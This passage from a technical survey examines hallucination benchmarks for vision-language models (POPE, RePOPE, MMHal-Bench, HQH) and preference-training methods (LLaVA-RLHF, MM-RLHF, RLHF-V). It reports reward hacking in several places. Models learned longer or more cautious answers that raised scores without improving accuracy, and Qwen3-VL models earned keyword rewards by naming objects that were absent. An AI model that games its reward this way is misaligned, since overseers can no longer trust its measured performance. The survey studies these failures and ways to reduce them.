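The judge model is the weak point of MMHal-Bench and GAVIE. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 5.72 and 5.89 on two runs of GAVIE, and the model in second place on one run was not among the top five on the other. The benchmarks' reliability is still respectable by the standards of psychology. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual range for established tests of people, and notes that low reliability limits how valid a test can be. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. MMHal-Bench has a reliability of 0.88, so its limit is $\sqrt{0.88} = 0.94$, and random variation in its scores doesn't explain why agreement with people is only 0.75. Yan and colleagues attribute the low agreement to language models being bad at grading how severe a hallucination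 is.

AMBER's captioning test and OpenCHAIR count only invented objects, so they miss other errors that the human judges marked, such as wrong colors.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard too, because people may agree that an answer is wrong but disagree about how many errors it contains. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, a model said that a black sheep was grazing. All three annotators marked a hallucination, but one marked four passages, another marked two, and the third marked the whole answer.

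### What happened to Qwen-VL-7B

Yan and colleagues published POPE results for four models on both versions of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Yes-rate, original | Accuracy, negated | Yes-rate, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| Otter | 66.1% | 75.9% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8% | 88.3% | 46.3% | 81.8% |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 54.8% | 20.2% | 49.7% | 18.4% |

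Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy falls from 79% to 50%, the level expected from guessing, when the questions are negated. Its accuracy and yes-rate imply that on the original questions it said yes for 61.6% of the objects that were present and 3.4% of those that were absent. On the negated questions it said yes 2.1% of the time whether or not the object was present. For example, when a table has no fork on it, the model correctly answers no to "Is there a fork?" but wrongly answers no to "Is there no fork?"

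Yan and colleagues attribute this to response bias, a tendency to answer yes or no regardless of the question. But a model that answers yes for 62% of present objects and 3% of absent ones is using the image, so bias can't be the only cause.

Alternatively, the models may not understand the negated question. Otter answered yes to 84% of the negated questions when the object was present, making yes the wrong answer, and to 77% when it was absent. A model that sometimes overlooks the word "no" would produce this pattern. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions from existing tests, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" The 20 models tested lost an average of 29.7 points of accuracy. The best, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people answered 89% of a sample of 100 correctly. One likely reason is that only 1.1% of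 the conversations in LLaVA's fine-tuning data contain the word "not".

POPE's 0.36 therefore reflects some mixture of response bias and trouble with negation, which the audit can't separate. The comparison with MMHal-Bench is also unfair, because the audit tested MMHal-Bench only with synonyms. A cleaner check for response bias would keep the question simple and change the image, as HallusionBench does. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses six benchmarks of paired prompts for this purpose, some with a changed image and some with a changed question.

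### One small change to the captioning prompt

In AMBER's captioning test, Yan and colleagues replaced the prompt "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image." The new wording means the same thing, but some models wrote far less in response to it.

| Model | Words, first prompt | Invented share of mentions | Words, second prompt | Invented share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
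| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 | 15.1% | 10 | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 81 | 8.5% | 11 | 3.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 | 10.9% | 23 | 4.4% |
| Otter | 47 | 10.2% | 63 | 12.8% |

Rewording the prompt cut the first model's hallucination rate by three quarters, with no change to its weights. The model did worse than Otter on the first prompt but much better on the second. On OpenCHAIR, the same rewording cut its rate from 52.5% to 26.1% and moved it from outside the top five to second place.

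Telling a model to be careful can have a similar effect. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) added warnings against hallucination before InstructBLIP's usual prompt, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 59.1% to 45.1%. Researchers who report a drop of this size from training should show that their method beats a good prompt.

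Preference training can shorten answers, just as a prompt can. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), one method of building preference pairs for Qwen2-VL-7B produced preferred answers about half as long as the rejected ones. Training on descriptions from those pairs cut caption length by more than 70%. Two other methods also reduced hallucinations but kept captions closer to their original length.

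Shorter captions don't always score better, though. In *BTS* (2026), a form of contrastive decoding cut LLaVA-1.5's captions from 84 words to 70, but the mention-level hallucination rate rose.

### HQH, the auditors' own benchmark

Yan and colleagues then built a benchmark, HQH, to avoid the faults they had found. It has 4,000 open-ended questions about images from Visual Genome, a public collection with detailed annotations. Each of eight categories has 500 questions: existence, count, color, action, position, comparison, surroundings and text. A language model drafted the questions from the annotations, and people reviewed every one.

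HQH uses GPT-4o, which sees only text, to check each answer for errors rather than rate it. GPT-4o first decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. The overall hallucination rate is the share of answers with a wrong main answer, a false additional claim, or both.

Counting wrong main answers and added false claims separately changes how some models compare. GLM-4V-9B, a 2024 model, got the main answer wrong 32.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o (33.0%). But it added 0.44 false claims per answer, twice as many as GPT-4o, so its overall rate was worse, at 42.2% against 37.0%.

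A model can also score better by saying less. MiniGPT-V2 accepts a short marker that identifies the prompt as a question about an image. With the marker, its overall rate fell from 76.0% to 62.2%. Fewer wrong main answers accounted for only about 5 of those 14 points. The rest came from fewer extra claims, which fell from 0.68 to 0.04 per answer.

HQH scores very well on Yan and colleagues' own measures, with 0.998 for repeatability, 0.99 for rewording and 0.96 for agreement with people. But they graded it themselves, and they designed it after seeing which formats scored badly. Its rewording test also used only synonyms, so its 0.99 isn't comparable with POPE's 0.36.

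### Wrong labels in POPE

Yan and colleagues found that 16% of the POPE questions they sampled had a wrong or unclear answer key. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the labels for all 500 of POPE's COCO images, with two people agreeing on each label. Of the questions whose official answer was yes, 9.3% were labeled wrongly and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those whose official answer was no, 1.7% were labeled wrongly and 4.3% were ambiguous. Overall, about 15% of the questions were wrongly labeled or ambiguous, close to Yan and colleagues' result.

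Wrong "yes" labels usually involve a similar object, such as a scooter labeled as a motorcycle or parsley labeled as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels come from objects that are hard to spot, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Whether a teddy bear counts as a bear is ambiguous. Yan and colleagues blame COCO's labels for the invalid questions in AMBER too, but that doesn't fit the AMBER paper's account, in which annotators made new lists of objects.

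Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both the original and the revised benchmark. The results for five of the models are below, with F1 averaged over POPE's three versions.

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
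| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

The models that fell answer yes more often than the ones that rose. Most of the wrong labels were yes labels, so the original key counted some false yes answers as correct, such as identifying the parsley as broccoli. On the random version, correcting the key raised InternVL2.5-26B's count of false yes answers from 60 to 111.

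Even a model that saw every image perfectly would have an accuracy between 85.5% and 94.5% on POPE, because it would disagree with the original answer key on all the wrong labels and perhaps on some ambiguous ones. The most accurate of the 17 models scored 90.5%, so POPE may be unable to measure further improvement in the best models.

Corrected labels also change the error counts of newer methods. *SpecLook* (2026) answers some questions from a single view of the image and checks others more carefully. On POPE, 234 of its single-view answers counted as wrong. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of those were correct and 41 belonged to ambiguous questions, which leaves 56 real errors.

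*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) released a corrected version of POPE, called POPE-R, before RePOPE appeared. Some recent papers, such as *Mask What Matters* (2026), use the RePOPE labels for the COCO images, while others keep the original labels, so two POPE scores may be based on different labels.

### Audits with newer models

The models Yan and colleagues tested are now three years old, but later work finds similar problems with newer ones. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested 40 open models, including some from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families. They ranked 18 of them by errors on questions about random objects, and again by hallucinations on questions about objects that the scene suggests. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.15, so a model's rank on one barely predicted its rank on the other.

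They also used POPE error to choose a model for tests in which 80% of the questions asked about objects that the scene suggests but does not contain. On COCO photographs, the chosen model's error rate was 3.4 points higher than that of the best available model. On two other photograph collections, the gaps were 13.4 and 21.2 points. POPE may be a fair guide to performance on COCO photographs, but it is a poor guide to performance on images from other sources.

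Small changes to the image can matter as much as changes to the question. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-2B multiple-choice questions about images they had shifted, rotated, cropped, rescaled or overlaid with text. At least one of these changes altered the model's answer for 37.6% of the images. Shifting the image turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so most of the instability did not show in the total score. On POPE, such changes could reduce false yes answers, but only by making models more cautious.

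Careful checks of new questions also find many faults. Kelly and colleagues reviewed the 251 families of questions that had passed their test with people, and removed 115 for problems such as ambiguity, a wrong answer key or unreliable grading. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) reports that its labels were valid for 95.3% of the objects marked present and 99.1% of those marked absent. That is a much lower error rate than POPE's, though the sample was small.

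Another way to find bad labels, which takes less work, is to look for questions on which every model gives the same "wrong" answer. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, found 134 such questions among the 1,500 multiple-choice questions in the MMStar test. People still have to review these questions, because models share mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. The method is little use for yes-or-no tests like POPE, where two wrong answers always match.

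### How to read a change in score

Scores vary more by chance when a benchmark has fewer questions. An accuracy of 85% on a 3,000-question version of POPE has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. *To See or To Please* (2026) used 600 POPE questions per model, so Qwen3-VL-8B's score of 88.5% has a margin of about 2.6 points. For CHAIR on 500 images, a response-level hallucination rate near 48% has a margin of about 4.4 points.

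When researchers test a model before and after training on the same questions, they can be more precise. If $b$ answers become correct and $c$ become wrong out of $n$, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b - c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

If training corrects 100 POPE answers and makes 70 others wrong, the gain is 1.0 point with a margin of error of about 0.9, so it is probably real. If it corrects 300 and makes 270 wrong, the gain is the same but the margin is 1.6, so the gain could be chance. The true margins are somewhat wider because POPE includes several questions about each image. Few papers report margins of error. *BTS* does, and for one of its methods the change in the mention-level rate could be anywhere from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 2.3.

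Comparisons between papers are much less certain. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, collected results from six papers that tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version of POPE. The unmodified model's F1 ranged from 73.5% to 82.1% across the six papers.

One possible cause is how the evaluation program determines the model's answer. Some programs compare the model's scores for the tokens "yes" and "no" instead of using the text it generates. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several tokens for each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and the model always answered with the capitalized tokens that begin with a space. When Jayakumar and Thilak compared the lowercase tokens without a space, the program counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". F1 fell from 82.2% to 76.1%, although the model's answers were the same.

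That 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvement that five of the six papers reported for their own methods on this version. None of the six describes how the answers were read, so readers can't tell whether this mistake affected the results. A gain measured within one paper is still informative if the researchers used the same prompt, program and labels before and after applying their method.

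A gain that passes all these checks may still come only from a change in how often the model answers yes or how much it writes, and limiting the length of answers only partly guards against this. With answers capped at 64 tokens, the method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 28.0% to 21.5%. But its captions averaged 28 words, compared with 50 for the unmodified model, so the drop doesn't show how much better the model became at recognizing objects.

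## LLaVA-RLHF: a reward model trained on human comparisons

In 2023, Sun and colleagues used RLHF to train LLaVA on human judgments of which answers hallucinate less. In a 2025 survey, Yu and colleagues call this method the first RLHF algorithm for vision-language models. Sun and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, ordinary RLHF, and RLHF with a reward model that also receives facts about the image.

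### Ten thousand comparisons

Before preference training, Sun and colleagues improved the supervised data. They kept 98,000 of the conversations that GPT-4 had written for LLaVA and added about 122,000 examples based on human annotations: yes-or-no questions from VQA-v2, multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and captions from Flickr30k. They trained LLaVA-SFT+ on this data and used it as the starting point for RLHF.

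The researchers had set aside another 60,000 of LLaVA's conversations. For 10,000 of these, the fine-tuned model wrote new final answers, choosing its words partly at random so that two answers to the same question would differ. Crowdworkers then compared the answers in pairs, at a total cost of $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison.

The workers first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. They chose the more helpful one only if the two were tied, so a dull but accurate answer should beat a thorough one with an invented detail. The paper prints three of the worked examples they received. In one, two answers advise a beginner skier about conditions like those in a photograph. Neither hallucinates, so the winner is the one with more detail about the risks. In another, about a sleeping cat, the label marks the first answer as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation,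 that answer gets the cat's paws wrong and the second is accurate. This contradiction may be only a misprint.

Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model on these choices, starting from the fine-tuned model. Its score therefore mixes accuracy with helpfulness, and a high score could be due to either. They mention a separate reward model for honesty as future work.

During reinforcement learning, the model answered 50,000 LLaVA questions that the researchers had set aside, plus 12,000 from A-OKVQA and 10,000 from VQA-v2. They used only the first question of each LLaVA conversation, because later questions follow GPT-4 answers that may contain hallucinations. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then made high-scoring answers more probable, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

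### Captions, correct answers and length

In early runs, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. It had started from the same model whose mistakes it was supposed to catch, so it had the same trouble reading images. Collecting new comparisons as the model changed would have been expensive, and Sun and colleagues doubted that it would fix the problem. Instead, they made three additions, which they call factual augmentation.

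The first gives the reward model text about the image. For COCO photographs this is five captions written by people, and for A-OKVQA questions it is three written explanations of the answer. The reward model receives the text both when it is trained on the comparisons and when it scores new answers, but the model that writes the answers is not given it. If an answer describes a dog on the sofa and all five captions describe a cat there, the reward model can give the answer a low score even if it can't identify the animal from the image. Captions help less with small details, such as the flavor of a yogurt, because people rarely mention them.

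The second addition is a reward for correct answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and the third is an adjustment for length. Together, the reward for an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$R = r_\phi(I, c, x, y) + s + k\,\frac{L}{896}$$

Here $c$ is the added text. For questions with a known answer, $s$ is 2 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The constant $k$ is −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions, and +2.5 for questions that need complex reasoning, so for those the "length penalty" is a small bonus. Unfinished answers lose 8 points.

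An extra 100 tokens lower the reward by about 4.5 points for a detailed description and by 1.1 points for a general question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 4.5 points means a 99% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. If the reward terms simply add up, making a description 100 tokens longer raises its total reward only when the reward model scores the longer version more than about 4.5 points higher.

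### What each kind of training changed

Sun and colleagues used three main tests. POPE and MMHal-Bench measure hallucination, and LLaVA-Bench, which came with the original LLaVA, measures general answer quality. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the model's answer alongside a reference answer, which text-only GPT-4 wrote from a description of the image. The score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference's, so a model can score above 100.

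These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Supervised data | Preference training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | None | – | 81.0 | 1.3 | 76.0 |
| Original LLaVA | Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 85.4 | 1.4 | 78.2 |
| Improved | None | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Improved | Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Improved | Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
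| Improved | Factual RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

The better supervised data raised the POPE score by 6.7 points, and no form of RLHF raised it further. The better data also accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8-point rise on MMHal-Bench. RLHF on the original data raised the POPE score by 2.2 points, about a third of the gain from the new data alone.

Ordinary RLHF with the 13B reward model raised LLaVA-Bench from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the scores on both hallucination tests unchanged. The larger reward model, which also received images at a higher resolution, improved LLaVA-Bench by 5.6 points over the smaller one. So a stronger reward model raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers without making them more accurate, at least on these tests. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability, the score fell from 52.1% before RLHF to 48.9% with this reward model and 51.4% with the factual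 version.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, saying that the model learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones because the ordinary reward model scored longer answers highly. This fits the results, but the ablation doesn't include answer lengths, so it doesn't show that length was the cause.

The table also doesn't separate the effects of the three factual additions, because its last row adds the captions, the reward for correct answers and the length adjustment all at once. The gain on MMHal-Bench could come from the captions helping the reward model detect false claims, or just from shorter answers with fewer claims. Lee's early-stopping experiment on other models shows how large the second effect can be.

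The length adjustment seems to have mattered, judging by LLaVA-Bench scores for each question type. The 7B model's score rose from LLaVA-SFT+ to the factual version by 4.2 points on conversation questions and 4.4 on detailed descriptions, but by 14.5 on complex reasoning, the only type for which longer answers received a bonus. The bonus was small, though, and reasoning questions may leave more room for helpful elaboration.

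One of the supervised runs is a reason to be cautious about MMHal-Bench scores. A model trained on LLaVA's data plus only the yes-or-no questions from VQA-v2 scored 2.0, almost as high as factual RLHF. But its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4, probably because it had learned to answer in a word or two.

### A gain of 0.3 on 96 questions

The ablation's main evidence that factual RLHF reduces hallucination is the rise in average score from 1.8 to 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. The benchmark has 96 questions, so seven answers moving from a 1 to a 5 would be enough to produce this rise.

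Sun and colleagues give no margin of error, but a rough one is easy to work out. GPT-4 found hallucinations in about two-thirds of the answers, which therefore scored between 0 and 2, and the rest scored between 3 and 6. Ratings spread out like this have a standard deviation of around 1.9. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' ratings on the same questions, the 95% margin for the difference in averages is

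$$1.96 \times 1.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{96}}$$

This gives 0.54 if the ratings are unrelated and 0.38 if their correlation is 0.5. The gain is smaller than either figure, so it could be chance.

Grading or training a model again can also shift its scores. The paper reports MMHal-Bench averages of 1.3 in the ablation and 1.55 in the detailed results for what appears to be the same model, the original 7B LLaVA. It doesn't explain the difference, which is nearly as large as the gain from factual RLHF.

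The detailed results also include the share of answers with a hallucination, and this did not fall. For the 7B model it was 67% before RLHF and 68% after. For the 13B model, whose average rating rose from 2.43 to 2.53, it was 55% before and 57% after. If fewer answers had contained hallucinations, these shares would have gone down. The ratings rose because GPT-4 found the answers more informative. (Human annotators later retested the model for *RLHF-V*.)

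The improvement also came on different types of question for the two model sizes, though each type has only twelve examples. The 7B model gained a full point on comparisons between objects, more than 40% of its total gain, while the 13B model got slightly worse at them. On questions about things that are not in the image, the 13B model improved from 1.75 to 2.67 and the 7B model fell from 2.08 to 1.83.

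### More cautious answers on POPE

POPE has far more questions and shows a clearer change. These figures are the 7B model's averages over POPE's three versions. The last two columns can be calculated from the accuracy and the yes-rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 69.1% | 77.3% | 96.5% | 58.2% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ | 83.1% | 47.1% | 80.2% | 14.0% |
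| After factual RLHF | 82.9% | 41.8% | 74.7% | 8.9% |

Supervised training on the improved data cut the rate of false "yes" answers from 58% to 14%. The model also missed more of the objects that were present, but its accuracy rose by 14 points, so its answers distinguished present objects from absent ones much better than before.

Factual RLHF lowered false yes answers by another 5 points, but it also lowered correct yes answers by 5 points, so accuracy barely changed. The 13B model changed in the same way, with false yes answers falling from 7.8% to 5.2% and correct ones from 76.0% to 72.8%. This is an improvement if only invented objects are counted, but judged by overall accuracy, the model only became more reluctant to say yes.

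LLaVA-RLHF was similarly cautious when asked the gender of the parked motorcycle's nonexistent rider. It replied that the image did not give enough information to determine the rider's gender and noted that the picture showed only a parked motorcycle. It then listed possible genders and warned against assumptions based on appearance. This is better than the earlier models' confident guesses, but it is several times longer than the correct answer, which is that nobody is riding the motorcycle.

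Sun and colleagues also tried using the factual reward model to remove poor examples from LLaVA's supervised data. They discarded 30%, 50% or 70% of it and trained new models on the rest. MMHal-Bench, POPE and MMBench scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the reward model was too weak, or that training needs to penalize a model's own bad answers.

### Twelve times as many comparisons

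Perhaps 10,000 quick comparisons were too few. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 120,000 for *MM-RLHF*. Over two months, more than 50 annotators judged answers from strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored each answer separately for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics before ranking it, and wrote down their reasons. A question that called for a long answer took more than eight minutes on average.

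The reward model they trained on this data writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. They used it to adjust DPO and not for reinforcement learning. If the preferred answer scores $\delta$ points higher than the other, the constant $\beta$ for that pair becomes

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

where $w$ and $k$ are settings. Pairs with a clear winner get a larger $\beta$, up to $1+w$ times the starting value $\beta_0$, which is meant to give them more influence on training.

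The results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a successor to LLaVA, resemble the 2023 results. Its score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 90.7 to 97.9. Its average rating on MMHal-Bench rose from 3.22 to 4.08, a much larger gain than Sun and colleagues' and probably not due to chance. Yet the share of answers with a hallucination was 38.5% (37 of 96) both before and after training. The share also changed little for two smaller models, from 49.0% to 46.3% for one and from 55.2% to 55.4% for the other.

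LLaVA-OneVision-7B did improve slightly on other tests. Its POPE scores rose by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the share of its captions with an invented object fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. It improved much more in conversation, where its win rate against other models on one test rose from 15.2% to 37.2%.

### Reward models that hardly need the image

A reward model can learn which answers people prefer without learning to check them against the image. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs, first with the images and then without them. On pairs from *RLHF-V*, the reward model picked the preferred answer 87.0% of the time with images and 85.5% without them. On the other two sets, removing the images lowered accuracy by 1.7 and 0.5 percentage points.

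The wording of the answers revealed which one was preferred. In one of the sets, POVID, the rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted. The hallucinations tend to add details the question didn't ask for, so a reward model can learn to reject such details even when they are true.

These learned patterns fail on other data. The normal reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but only 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. On pairs from those other datasets, their accuracy was 39.5 points lower where the text-only model was wrong than where it was right.

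Length explained only part of the text-only reward models' accuracy. In the *RLHF-V* data, the preferred answer was the longer one 67.8% of the time. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that length did not predict the preferred answer, the models' accuracy dropped only slightly. A length penalty like the one in LLaVA-RLHF would therefore leave most of the textual clues these models use in place.

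Their remedy is to train the two reward models side by side and give each pair a weight of

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where the two terms are the losses of the text-only model and the normal one. If both have a loss of 0.2, the pair gets a weight of 0.5. If the text-only model has a loss of 1.8 and the normal one 0.2, the weight is 0.9, so pairs that require the image count for more. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, at a cost of 1.2 points on familiar data.

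They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers by InternVL2-8B. A judge that could see the images rated the chosen answers on MMHal-Bench. The average was 3.26 without selection, 3.43 to 3.70 with the normal reward models, and 3.61 to 3.74 with the reweighted ones. So even a flawed reward model can pick out better answers, though these averages, like the earlier ones, reflect informativeness as well as accuracy. For two of the three training sets, reweighting added no more than 0.06, far too small a difference to detect with 96 questions.

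Large general-purpose models have a similar weakness when they act as judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the image lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human preferences by only 1.0 point on one benchmark and 3.2 on another. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 59.0 points higher when they preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. The gap was still 44.6 points after the researchers made the answers equal in length. In one case, the judge preferred an answer that invented a name for a park, even though it had correctly said, when asked directly, that the image did not show the name.

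Like Sun and colleagues' captions, their solution gives the judge a written account to compare the answers with. People wrote the captions for LLaVA-RLHF, but here the judge writes the account by correcting the candidate answers against the image, so the method depends on how accurately it interprets the image. Accuracy rose by up to 9.8 points.

### Do stronger reward models solve it?

Reward models have become much better at recognizing hallucinations in test pairs. VL-RewardBench includes pairs in which one answer contains more hallucinations than the other. The *MM-RLHF* reward model picks the better answer in 50.5% of them, about chance, which may help explain why the hallucination rate did not change. Skywork-VL-Reward gets 79.8%, according to *Learning What Matters* (2026). *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reaches 92.2% with a 7B reward model trained on 2.8 million pairs.

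However, a reward model that is accurate on one kind of pair may be much less accurate on others. In the *BaseReward* experiments, a reward model trained only on the RLAIF-V preference data scored 92.4% on the hallucination pairs but 61.2% on pairs that test general correctness in another benchmark. Such a gap would be expected if the model had learned what hallucinations look like in a particular dataset. Overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose only modestly with model size, from 79.8% for a 7B model to 82.8% for a 32B model. Adjusting the scores for answer length did not help.

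*Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed reward model with a second copy of the vision-language model, which learns to judge answers while the first learns to write them. The method improved answers from Qwen3-VL at three sizes, but the tests cover safety, conversation and general visual skills, and none is dedicated to hallucination.

Giving the reward model reference answers is still common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a recent method, ContextRL, that gives the reward model complete reference solutions. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information helps by adding it one piece at a time, which Sun and colleagues had not done. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using rewards based on automatic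 rules rather than human preferences. The first reward depended only on the form of the answer and favored refusals. The second added a check for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added a check for keywords that suggested visual evidence. They then used a much larger model to judge what share of the answers exploited the reward.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
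| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answer and visual keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Reference answers reduced reward hacking at every model size, and so did using a larger model, but neither eliminated it. The 32B model with reference answers did best, yet 26.4% of its answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. Visual keywords made reward hacking slightly worse at every size, because a model could earn the extra reward by naming objects whether or not they were in the image.

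On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language model that compared the answer's evidence with the image. Rewarding visual evidence then lowered the rate of reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that such rewards help only when the checker is reliable. But the task changed along with the checker, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the checker.

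## RLHF-V: human corrections of the wrong passages

For *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct individual answers by Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, rewriting only the passages that the image did not support. For LLaVA-RLHF, by contrast, crowdworkers picked the better of two whole answers. In each resulting RLHF-V preference pair, the corrected answer was the winner and the original the loser. The team collected about 1,400 pairs, using prompts from Muffin's training data and GPT-4-written requests to describe an image.

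### Why rewrite instead of rank

Long answers about images are hard to rank because one may get the objects right but their positions wrong, while another does the reverse. Yu and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. Even a clear preference doesn't supply the correct answer. If both answers misread a clock, for example, an annotator has to write a correction to give the model the right time.

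A ranking also covers every difference between two answers, including style and word choice, so a model needs many pairs to learn which ones mattered. A corrected answer differs from the original only where the annotator found a mistake. Yu and colleagues expected training on corrections to require less data and to prevent reward hacking.

The second hope was too optimistic. Li and colleagues' reward models could usually pick out the corrected answer without seeing the image, so the text itself contains clues to which answer was corrected. Corrections also don't fix omissions. If a description of the fridge never mentions the milk, correcting its false statements won't add the milk, and the pair doesn't train the model to cover more of the image.

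It can also be unclear which words need correcting. Yu and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) reports that in the SHEEP dataset, where three people marked the wrong words in each answer, 80% to 86% of all marked characters were marked by only one person. For example, some annotators also marked true details that accompanied a wrong one.

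In the earlier *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had people mark passages without correcting them. Ten annotators went through 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP had written for 4,000 COCO images and labeled each passage as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. Without using pairs, training then made the accurate passages more probable and the inaccurate ones less probable, relative to the reference model. On 50 other images, the accurate share of the descriptive text rose from 71% to 83%.

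A vaguer description can score well on that measure, and Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions became slightly more generic. They also tried discouraging analysis along with inaccurate passages, which left accuracy at 70%. InstructBLIP often ended its answers with a sentence of analysis, and they suspect that without it the model wrote longer answers, describing the image even after it had no accurate details left to add. Yu and colleagues object that such marks show a model what to avoid but not what to write instead.

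### The weighted loss

Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. RLHF-V uses a weighted average in which corrected tokens count for more. Let $U$ be the tokens the annotator left alone and $C$ the tokens in the corrected passages. The score of an answer is

$$S_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{|U| + \gamma |C|}\left[\sum_{i \in U} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid I, x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in C} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid I, x, y_{<i})\right]$$

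and the loss has the same form as before:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[S_\theta(y_w) - S_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[S_\theta(y_l) - S_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Yu and colleagues set $\gamma = 5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Dividing by the total weight keeps an answer's length from affecting its score.

Suppose the model writes "The middle shelf holds juice and yogurt" and the annotator changes "juice" to "milk". If each word is one token, the six unchanged tokens have a weight of 1 each and the corrected token has a weight of 5, for a total of $6 + 5 = 11$. The corrected word has 5/11 of the weight, or 45%, compared with 14% if all seven words counted equally.

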